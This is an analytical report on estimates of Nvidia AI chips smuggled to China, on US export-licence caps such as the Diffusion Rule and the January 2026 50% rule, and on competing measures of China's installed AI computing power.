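Two earlier estimates are lower, by an amount that depends on the unit and the period. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers only 2024. ChinaTalk estimated smuggling for 2025 and added the CNAS figure to get a cumulative total. Epoch AI put all three on the same basis.

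| Median (90% interval), in thousands | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136 (17–772) | – | 169 (66–440) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216 (123–388) | 280 (110–751) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103 (13–599) | – | 159 (64–419) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| H100e, through 2025 | – | 452 (194–1,300) | 663 (294–1,593) |

For 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips and 54% higher in H100e. The gap is wider in H100e mainly because the two estimates assume different mixes of models. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, partly because the *Financial Times* described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available model. ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s.

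ChinaTalk's cumulative figure also mixes the two units. ChinaTalk counted the CNAS median, which CNAS rounds to 140,000 chips, as 140,000 H100e, reasoning that smugglers would mostly choose H100s and H200s. Epoch AI reads the CNAS model as implying that about a third of those chips were weaker A100s, which would make the 140,000 chips equivalent to only 103,000 H100e. Using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to about 415,000 H100e.

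The three estimates are not independent. Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk ran a simulation similar to CNAS's. All three also depend on a small number of news reports and court cases. After the Supermicro charges became public, ChinaTalk retroactively raised its lower bound for 2025. That single case increased its median for the year by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

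CNAS also found 132 listings for chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the stock that sellers advertised implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This is a stock held by dealers on one date, so it isn't directly comparable with the 140,000 chips smuggled over the whole year. Two dealers could also advertise the same servers, and CNAS describes the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

US officials have given a much lower estimate, that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. That is hard to reconcile with the Supermicro charges, since $510 million worth of servers would account for about 16,000 chips in a few weeks. But it is within the CNAS range for 2024, which starts at about 10,000.

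### The choice of denominator

The same amount of smuggling can look minor or very serious, depending on what it is compared with.

| Smuggled chips | Compared with | Share or ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: 660,000 H100e through 2025 | All AI chips sold worldwide | 3% |
| Epoch AI: 660,000 H100e through 2025 | All AI computing power in China | About a third |
| ChinaTalk: 452,000 H100e through 2025 | Foreign chips that China bought legally | 98% |
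| CNAS: 140,000 chips in 2024 | Training capacity that China acquired in 2024 | 10% (1–40%) |
| CNAS: 140,000 chips in 2024 | Capacity for running models that China acquired in 2024 | 6% (1–30%) |

The first figure is useful to someone estimating the world's installed base, who can safely ignore a 3% error in where the chips are. It has little bearing on whether export controls work, because smuggled chips would be a small part of the world total even if China depended on them entirely.

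China's installed base is a better denominator for questions about what Chinese companies can build. Smuggled chips' share of that base is very uncertain, since they also count toward the total. If China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories, as Epoch AI's figures imply, the share would be 19% at the low end of the smuggling estimate and 57% at the high end.

CNAS compares one year's smuggling with one year's acquisitions, so both figures are flows. The smuggled share is lower for running models than for training them because China could still legally buy the H20 in 2024, and that chip's fast memory makes it much more useful for running models than for training.

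Smuggling probably increased, but CNAS's 2025 figure of 10% and Epoch AI's 2026 figure of a third don't show by how much, because the first covers a single year and the second covers everything accumulated. Epoch AI's annual estimates are a better guide. Between 2024 and 2025, the median estimate rose 1.7-fold in chips and threefold in H100e.

About three-quarters of the smuggled computing power therefore arrived in 2025. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to the H20 ban, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers, and thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may have reduced the flow. But even if annual smuggling had fallen to zero from 1 January 2026, the smuggled installed base would have shrunk by only 3% by the end of the year, from 660,000 H100e to about 640,000, assuming a permanent failure rate of 3%.

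### Megaspeed's imports and inventory

Megaspeed is a rare case where deliveries to one company can be compared with the chips found at its sites. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. These figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, according to the Thai news site Thairath Online, which summarised a Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia's staff catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted by Epoch AI. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports.

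The amount of missing computing power depends on which chip models are missing. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the missing chips are B200s, which gives 111,000 H100e. If they were all H100s, the figure would be 50,000 H100e.

Part of the difference could have innocent explanations. Chips that arrived after an inspection would appear in the imports but not in the inventory, and others could have been in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia's staff didn't visit. A server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear as an import in both countries. The customs data and the inventory may also use different definitions of a GPU. Jensen Huang, for example, has counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package as separate GPUs.

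Delay is a weaker explanation if most of the missing chips had arrived long before. Crypto News Navigator, a much less reliable source than the others, reported that most of the Blackwells had been in the region for over six months and that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them. An inventory of 86,000 with only a few thousand Blackwells would contain about 80,000 older GPUs. But more than half of the imports were Blackwells, which leaves at most 68,000 older ones, so at least one of the counts must be incomplete or use a different definition.

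Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It still stands by a December 2025 statement that inspections by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has also described the allegations as thoroughly investigated and "debunked". Huang told the US Senate that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion from Malaysia, though it had blacklisted Megaspeed for suspicious activity, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that, according to US authorities, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

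A clean inspection is useful but not conclusive evidence. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed auditors thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in showing that its chips stayed where it sold them.

Megaspeed's chips may now be even harder to count. In April 2026, the data-centre operator Bridge removed Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware, so a count at that site would no longer find any chips Megaspeed had moved elsewhere. Malaysian officials said in November they were checking whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Megaspeed has since announced its own inventory audit, which could settle part of the question if it covers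 serial numbers as well as totals.

### Court cases since April 2026

The evidence behind Epoch AI's two largest cases has strengthened since the estimate came out. In August, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, for allegedly helping cover up exports of AI servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). In October, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor charged alongside Liaw, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial.

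Sun's plea makes it much harder to deny that a scheme existed. But an analyst would need to know whether all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, and the plea doesn't establish that.

On 8 December, prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the same case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the conspirators diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed, helped coordinate the shipments to China and used his own companies to hide who the servers were for. He is a fugitive, and no court has tested the allegations.

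The new charges raise the possibility that the database counts some servers twice, once in the Megaspeed case and once in the Supermicro case. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the unnamed company in the Supermicro case as separate because they appeared to be different companies with different suppliers. If the two cases overlapped completely, the total would fall from 282,000 H100e to about 171,000, and the rough calculation above would give 430,000 instead of 610,000 at a detection rate of 25%.

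The charges also make it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. If all 50,000 did, and none were in the Supermicro servers, the same calculation would give about 790,000 H100e. A third possibility is that Shao's companies bought servers that appear in neither set of records, which would add to both the known cases and the total.

Other cases will probably add to the known total. A Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight GPUs per server, that would be about 7,300 chips. Gerut quotes a lawyer who says most export investigations take years, so cases from 2024 and 2025 could keep emerging long after those years' sales figures are final.

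### Gaps in trade figures

Trade statistics allow another comparison, because the exporting and importing countries should both record the same shipment. Suppose, hypothetically, that over two years China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 100,000 chips at the average price in the Supermicro case. That would be a generous upper limit, since the category would also include servers without AI chips.

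This difference would arise if exporters concealed shipments in Malaysia and importers declared them in China. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal within China, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

But two countries' records of the same trade often differ for ordinary reasons. Customs offices commonly record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by their next destination. A server built in Malaysia and sent through Singapore could therefore appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. The two countries may also differ in how they classify servers or treat goods from free-trade zones. Import values usually include freight and insurance, though these would explain only a small part of a sixfold difference. Even servers missing from Malaysia's records might contain chips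 that China could legally import, such as the H20 before April 2025.

Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025, more than the $4.88 billion it imported in all of 2024, according to Taiwanese trade data cited in TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The increase raised suspicions that companies were sending chips on to China, but Malaysia was also building large data centres, some of them for Chinese customers. The import figures would be the same whether the chips stayed in Malaysia for local use, served Chinese companies from there, or went on to China.

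## What export licences and caps count

Customs figures record a shipment after it has crossed a border. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on an export licence earlier, while it can still stop the shipment, so licensing controls new deliveries.

A limit on quantity can still refer to a stock. Suppose a government wants to limit a country to 50,000 H100s, and the country has imported 40,000 over the past two years and scrapped 5,000 of those. If the limit applies to each year's imports, the country can buy another 50,000 this year. If it applies to all imports so far, the country can buy 10,000, and if it applies to chips in use, 15,000. In each case officials approve or refuse the next shipment, but they count it against a different total.

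The United States has written two limits on AI chip exports: a fixed cap for each of many countries in January 2025, and a ratio for exports to China in January 2026. Both depend mainly on running totals that cannot fall.

### The Diffusion Rule's country caps

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last days of the Biden administration. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains, with exceptions that mainly helped close US allies. Most other countries not under a US arms embargo got a cap of 790 million TPP each for 2025 through 2027. In H100s that is

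790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

or roughly 20,000 B200s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called this an "installed base" allocation, but the cap measured something much closer to cumulative sales than to chips in use. According to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS would count exports and re-exports from 1 January 2025, and a public dashboard would compare each country's allocation with its "TPP licensed to date". Chips delivered before 2025 were therefore outside the count, even if they were still running. The licensed total also would not fall when a chip failed or its owner scrapped it, because the licence would still have been issued.

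BIS's count also differed from cumulative sales, because BIS counted chips when it approved a licence. A country could have used part of its allocation on chips that never arrived. The law firm Gibson Dunn described the system as "metered" in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). The term fits because the count, like a water meter, did not subtract chips that later went out of use.

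Ignoring retirement would have made little difference by the end of 2027. If a country had bought all 50,000 H100s on the first day and lost 3% a year to permanent failures, about 45,600 would still have worked three years later. The starting date mattered more, because a country that already had 40,000 H100s could have reached 90,000, while one that started with none would have had to stop at 50,000.

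A fixed cap on cumulative licences eventually turns into a ban. Once a country has used its allocation, it can't replace chips that wear out, so its installed base shrinks towards zero. BIS could have avoided this by setting new allocations after 2027, but it declined to say in advance what they would be, citing changes in national security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry.

### Chips outside the country caps

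Small orders didn't count towards the caps. The rule let a buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an ordinary licence. This spared universities and smaller companies a long application, but many small orders could together have exceeded the country's allocation.

BIS also planned separate allowances for companies it approved as "validated end users" after checking their security. A company with national status would get its own allowance in each country where BIS approved it, rising in steps to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, more than six times the country cap. Companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries could apply, and once approved, their chips would no longer count against the host country's allocation.

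The official count could have differed greatly from a country's actual installed base. The example that follows is a hypothetical country at the end of 2027 that has retired no accelerators.

| Source of the chips | H100s in the country | H100s counted towards the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Already there at the end of 2024 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 20 small buyers, each ordering 1,500 a year | 90,000 | 0 |
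| One approved company using its full allowance | 320,000 | 0 |
| Total | 490,000 | 50,000 |

BIS would have had records of the approved company's chips, so officials would have known about them. But anyone who read the dashboard as a measure of the country's computing power would have been wrong by a factor of almost ten.

The largest operators from the United States and its close allies could apply for universal status, which limited where a company put shares of its AI computing power rather than setting a fixed number of chips. A company had to keep at least 75% of that power in the United States and close allies, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. A US company also had to keep at least half of it in the United States.

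These percentages come closest to a limit on stock, because they apply to the chips a company has and where it has them. A cloud company with 2 million H100e could put up to 500,000 outside the allied group, with no more than 140,000 in any one country. Suppose it put 140,000 in Brazil and later scrapped 400,000 H100e of old chips in the United States. If BIS applied the percentages to chips in use, Brazil's share would rise from 7% to 8.75%, and the company would be over the limit without exporting anything more. It could get back under the limit by moving chips out of Brazil or buying more at home.

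None of this was tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and US partners had protested the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made advanced chips. No country-wide caps of this kind are in force now.

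### The 50% rule for H200-class chips

BIS's January 2026 rule made it possible for companies to get licences to sell China the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips. Before that, BIS had presumed that it would refuse. The applicant must now show, among other things, that

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of the TPP of the same chip shipped to US customers for use in the United States

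The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts US shipments from the date the chip first went to commercial customers to the date of the licence application. Because the limit compares shipments of the same model, it amounts to one chip for China for every two shipped in the United States. The applicant must also give BIS the total number of units shipped to US customers, which outside analysts usually have to estimate.

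In this hypothetical example, American customers buy 600,000 of a new chip over three years, then switch to a newer model and start scrapping the old one. The last three columns compare the actual rule with two alternatives, one based on chips still in use in the United States and one based on each year's US sales.

| Year | US sales | US sales since launch | Still in use in the US | Limit on total exports, actual rule | Limit on total exports, if based on US chips in use | Limit on the year's exports, if based on the year's US sales |
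|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 550,000 | 300,000 | 275,000 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 600,000 | 350,000 | 300,000 | 175,000 | 0 |

Under the actual rule, the limit stays at 300,000 after US owners scrap 250,000 chips. If China buys its full allowance and none of its chips fail, it will have 300,000 at the end of the fourth year, while the United States will have 350,000. If US owners scrap another 250,000 the next year, China will have three times as many chips of this model as the United States, even though every export was within the limit.

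That is less alarming than it sounds, because the American companies presumably replaced the old chips with better ones. But it means the 50% figure doesn't limit China's share of the chips in use, even for a single model.

The actual rule also lets unused allowance accumulate. If Chinese companies bought nothing for three years, they could still apply for all 300,000 chips in the fourth year, even though American sales had stopped by then. A limit based on each year's sales would allow the same total, but only if they used their full allowance every year.

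Later movements of the American chips don't change the calculation either. When the cloud company in the earlier example sold its 100,000 H100s to Japan, those chips left the US installed base. If they were originally sold for use in the United States, they would still count as US shipments under the rule and would support 50,000 exports to China.

The limit applies separately to each chip, which BIS identifies by its TPP, memory, connections and power consumption. Nvidia couldn't use this route for a new model designed only for the Chinese market, because a chip with no US shipments would have an allowance of zero. But every eligible model that sells well in the United States adds its own allowance.

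BIS decides each case and can refuse a licence even if the exports meet the 50% limit. Applicants must also show that the exports won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. These conditions concern current supply, whereas the 50% limit depends on sales since launch.

The new policy is also geographically narrow, covering only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of refusal, as does a company in Singapore that wants to re-export its H200s to China. Every shipment under the policy must also pass a review by an independent American laboratory, which gives BIS another record of what left the country. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch, so the review confirms the type of chip more than the number.

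### Why officials might prefer a total that never falls

A cap on chips in use would fit the aim of limiting a country's computing power better than either US rule, but it would be much harder to enforce. BIS knows how many chips it has licensed but not how many their owners have scrapped. If scrapping a chip gave the owner permission to buy another, a dishonest company could report 5,000 working chips as scrapped, hide them and import 5,000 more. BIS would need to inspect the chips reported as scrapped, and the fake servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case suggest that even an inspection can fail. Under a cumulative total, a company would gain nothing by falsely reporting chips as scrapped.

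Cumulative caps also discourage one kind of stockpiling fairly well. An annual quota that expires in December gives a company a reason to buy chips it doesn't yet need. Under the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap, buying early would only have used up allowance that the country could have used later. BIS also started the count about two weeks before it published the rule and more than four months before companies had to comply, which reduced the benefit of a last-minute rush. But chips bought before 2025 didn't count toward the cap, so the rule benefited countries that had stockpiled by then.

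The 50% limit offers less protection because it doesn't stop a buyer from taking several years' allowance at once. But it does prevent Nvidia from favouring Chinese customers over American ones for long, because Nvidia has to sell a model in the United States first, and the limit grows only if those sales continue.

BIS wanted the Diffusion Rule to give the industry a predictable three-year plan, and a published cap makes planning easier. But a fixed cap becomes more restrictive as the world's computing power grows. An allocation of 50,000 H100s was about 0.25% of all the computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and would have been about 0.13% by September 2026 if cumulative sales had reached nearly 40 million H100e. The cap was also the same for many countries of very different sizes. BIS could have adjusted the cap, but that would have made it somewhat less predictable.

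Under the ratio, a chip's allowance rises automatically with American demand. Nvidia can work out today's limit from its own records, but a Chinese company can't know how many chips it will be able to buy next year. The ratio also doesn't account for the chips China already has from earlier legal purchases, smuggling or its own factories, so two countries with very different installed bases would get the same allowance.

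Some critics object to selling China the chips at all. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a January hearing warned that wider access could greatly strengthen China's AI and military programmes. Changing how the chips are counted wouldn't address that objection, though lowering the limit might.

Enforcing either limit depends on BIS checking the numbers companies supply. BIS has promised to do so routinely for the 2026 rule. But its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. That pressure is a reason to want the figures published, though it doesn't show that anyone skipped the calculation.

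### Approvals and shipments to China

Licence applications are normally confidential. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the Export Control Reform Act to release records on China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips there, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mast opposes these sales and has sponsored a bill to restrict them, so he had a reason to publicise a large number, but the figures come from BIS's tables.

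EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that those tables are dated 11 May 2026 and describe the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each had approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. AMD had approval to sell 75,000 chips each to DiDi, Kuaishou, a ByteDance subsidiary and a Tencent subsidiary. Including their subsidiaries, ByteDance and Tencent could therefore have bought up to 150,000 chips each.

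Two months later, on 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began around August, after China approved imports case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's US allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, and that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

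That last condition fits awkwardly with the US rule. Hong Kong counts as part of China for US export controls, so chips could go there under the new licensing policy, but a data centre in Southeast Asia would not qualify.

*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, says Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its third fiscal quarter. At the 2025 price range of $22,000 to $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 to 109,000 chips. The number could be lower if the revenue includes whole servers or if Nvidia charged more to cover the US government's fee, which Tom's Hardware puts at 25%.

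| Stage | AI chips for China | Share of chips requested |
|---|---|---|
| Companies requested | 3.4 million | 100% |
| BIS approved, by 11 May 2026 | 879,000 | 26% |
| Nvidia sold in its third quarter (rough estimate) | 80,000–109,000 | 2–3% |

The last row leaves out Nvidia's small shipments before that quarter and any sales by AMD, but including them would probably still leave a very large gap. A critic could rightly cite 879,000 approvals as evidence of a permissive policy, and in July a defender could rightly answer that almost nothing had shipped. An estimate of China's installed base should start from deliveries.

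The two US limits would also treat these approvals differently. Counted as H100s, 879,000 chips come to about 13.9 billion TPP, almost 18 times the Diffusion Rule's allocation for one country. China was never eligible for an allocation, but under the rule's method all of the chips would have counted by May. The 50% limit applies to exported chips, so approvals that never lead to shipments don't count toward it.

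The 50% limit is unlikely to be what held sales back. To export 109,000 H200s, Nvidia would have needed to ship about 218,000 in the United States since launch, far fewer than the 4 million Hopper chips it had sold outside China by October 2025. The limit could matter more for AMD. If all 300,000 AMD chips listed above were MI325Xs, AMD would have to ship 600,000 MI325Xs to American customers before it could export them all. But the approvals may include other models, and AMD doesn't have to export every chip BIS approves.

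Chinese import restrictions are a better explanation for the slow start. By 17 November Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, and its forecast for the next quarter included no licensed sales of them. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter, so it could stop without much effect on its worldwide sales.

### Later rules and bills

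The January 2026 policy for China still applies, but BIS tightened other controls in November. It placed a limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, required licences for five more countries and, according to Morrison Foerster, restored earlier requirements for several groups of countries that the Diffusion Rule had brought under its worldwide system. The public can comment on the changes until 19 January 2027.

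A worldwide licence requirement, even with many exceptions, would have given BIS a record of chips going to most of the world. With the return to a list of countries, BIS sees licence applications only for the listed destinations and for certain users elsewhere. Sellers' reports on exempt buyers in the five additional countries let it also count the chips sold to those buyers.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a direct part in licensing by subjecting AI chip exports to the kind of review it uses for arms sales. Mast introduced the bill in December 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 the next month, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call (2026). Some in the Trump White House opposed the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) describes a draft that would require the government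 to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's H20. Tom's Hardware, however, describes the bill as allowing H20 exports without a licence to buyers that aren't on a US blacklist.

Under that system, Congress would review proposed sales, much as BIS does now. Lawmakers could add up the notifications to get a running total, but it would include sales that never went ahead and leave out chips that China already had. The SAFE Chips Act, proposed in December 2025, also aims to restrict sales of advanced chips to countries such as China and Russia. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee has also advanced, concerns the security of chips after export.

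## How the choice of measure changes estimates of China's computing power

US licence records leave out much of Chinese companies' computing power, because those companies also buy Chinese-made chips, obtain smuggled ones and rent chips abroad. Estimates of China's share of the world total differ mostly because analysts count different things. Published estimates range from about 5% to 14%, while comparisons of annual output often put the share at only a few per cent.

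### Cumulative sales

Epoch AI has published two estimates of China's share based on cumulative sales. In one, from April 2026, it estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold through 2025, and that their share had been falling. That estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, but not smuggled chips or those from smaller Chinese makers.

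The other share comes from customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. The chips could be traced because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

The two shares are roughly compatible. Five per cent of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide is 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling adds 660,000, and the smaller Chinese makers add about 200,000. The total is about 1.86 million H100e, or a little over 9% of worldwide sales.

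何 reports that China's share was about 18% by number of chips. The average chip in China was therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The article also puts the US share of new computing power at 78% in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022, so recent additions show a faster shift towards the United States than the running total does.

ChinaTalk estimated China's computing power from four sources.

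| Source of computing power | H100e, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is 14% of the computing power sold worldwide. Without the rented chips it is 1.8 million H100e, or 9%, which is close to Epoch AI's customs figure. The first three rows are cumulative sales, with nothing subtracted for chips that have burned out. The fourth is capacity that Chinese companies can use now, so the total mixes two measures.

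H20s make up about three-quarters of the legally bought foreign chips but less than half of their computing power. Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e made in China, based on their datasheets. ChinaTalk counts the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, as about 0.77 of an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60% as well as an H100. Using their figure would reduce the total by about 110,000 H100e.

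### Annual output

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, compares Huawei's annual production with Nvidia's. In its aggressive scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. McGuire estimates that Huawei would then produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. His median scenario halves the number of chips and puts Huawei under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027.

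For 2025, the aggressive scenario may be closer to the truth. McGuire describes 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had already published an estimate of 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues. For 2026, even McGuire's median of 1 million chips could be too high. Patel's team expected Chinese factories to make only enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei's output in 2026 would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

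Huawei's output can grow quickly while its share falls. McGuire's median scenario works out to roughly 0.3 million H100e in 2025, 0.6 million in 2026 and 1 million in 2027, counting the 910C as 0.77 of an H100 and its successor, the Ascend 950, as about half of one. Production more than triples, but Huawei falls further behind Nvidia each year.

The choice of unit also affects annual comparisons. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about 1 million GPUs to China in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. The ratio of Nvidia to Huawei is about five to one in chips, but only a little over two to one in H100 equivalents if all the Nvidia chips were H20s.

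The most striking ratios appear in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). IFP, the Institute for Progress, is a Washington think tank that favours tight export controls. It examined possible sales of the B30A, a chip with half the power of Nvidia's B300, and compared what each country would acquire during 2026. American firms would produce computing power equal to 6.89 million B300s, US buyers would get 75% of it, and China would make the equivalent of 167,000. With exports banned and no smuggling, the US advantage would be

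0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 0.167 million ≈ 31

If smugglers took 4% of American output to China, the ratio of computing power acquired by the United States to that acquired by China would fall to about 12. If Nvidia sold B30As to China on the scale of its sales there before the controls, the ratio would be 4. In the most permissive scenario, China would acquire 1.1 times as much computing power as the United States.

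The same report puts the existing US lead in AI supercomputers at about fivefold. This is a ratio of stocks, and it would change much less in response to the 2026 flows. If the United States starts the year with 500 units and China with 100, and the US stock grows 2.5-fold, the United States adds 750 units.

| US advantage in 2026 acquisitions | China adds | US lead in stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|
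| 31 times (ban, no smuggling) | 24 | 10 times |
| 12 times (ban, with smuggling) | 63 | 7.7 times |
| 4 times (B30A sales) | 188 | 4.3 times |

Using IFP's numbers, an opponent of B30A sales could say that they would cut the American advantage from 31 to 4, and a supporter could say that they would cut it from 5 to 4.3. The fairest comparison is probably between the leads at the end of the year, 10 with a fully effective ban and 4.3 with the sales, which is still a large difference. President Trump later declined to allow B30A sales, according to McGuire.

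### Chips in use

The day after its first estimate, ChinaTalk published a second one based on how much computing power China uses. It added up the computing power needed to serve China's AI models and to train new ones, including a training cluster of about 128,000 H100e, for a minimum of 558,000 H100e. Many chips are idle, in reserve or not yet online, so ChinaTalk assumed 20% utilisation across the whole stock, which gives a total of 2.8 million H100e.

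This matches the supply estimate almost exactly, though the two writers compared their work only after finishing. But the match depends heavily on the 20% figure, which came from conversations and a range that others had proposed. At 30% the estimate would be 1.9 million, and at 15% it would be 3.7 million. The agreement is decent evidence that the total is in the low millions, but weak evidence that it is 2.8 million.

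China's government publishes its own stock figure. The country had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to an official of the industry ministry quoted by 周 and 赵 (2026) in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. The June figure was 2,185 EFLOPS, and 周 and 唐 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, specify that it refers to 16-bit operations. An H100 performs about 988 trillion of those a second, so if the September figure uses the same precision,

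2,592 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (988 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 million H100e

Neither announcement defines which machines count. The total could include old or weak processors, or chips that owners have installed but not switched on. It presumably excludes chips rented abroad, and owners of smuggled chips may not report them. The ministry also gave an occupancy rate of 71.4% for the racks in China's computing facilities, but that rate covers facilities of every kind and doesn't show how many AI chips are running.

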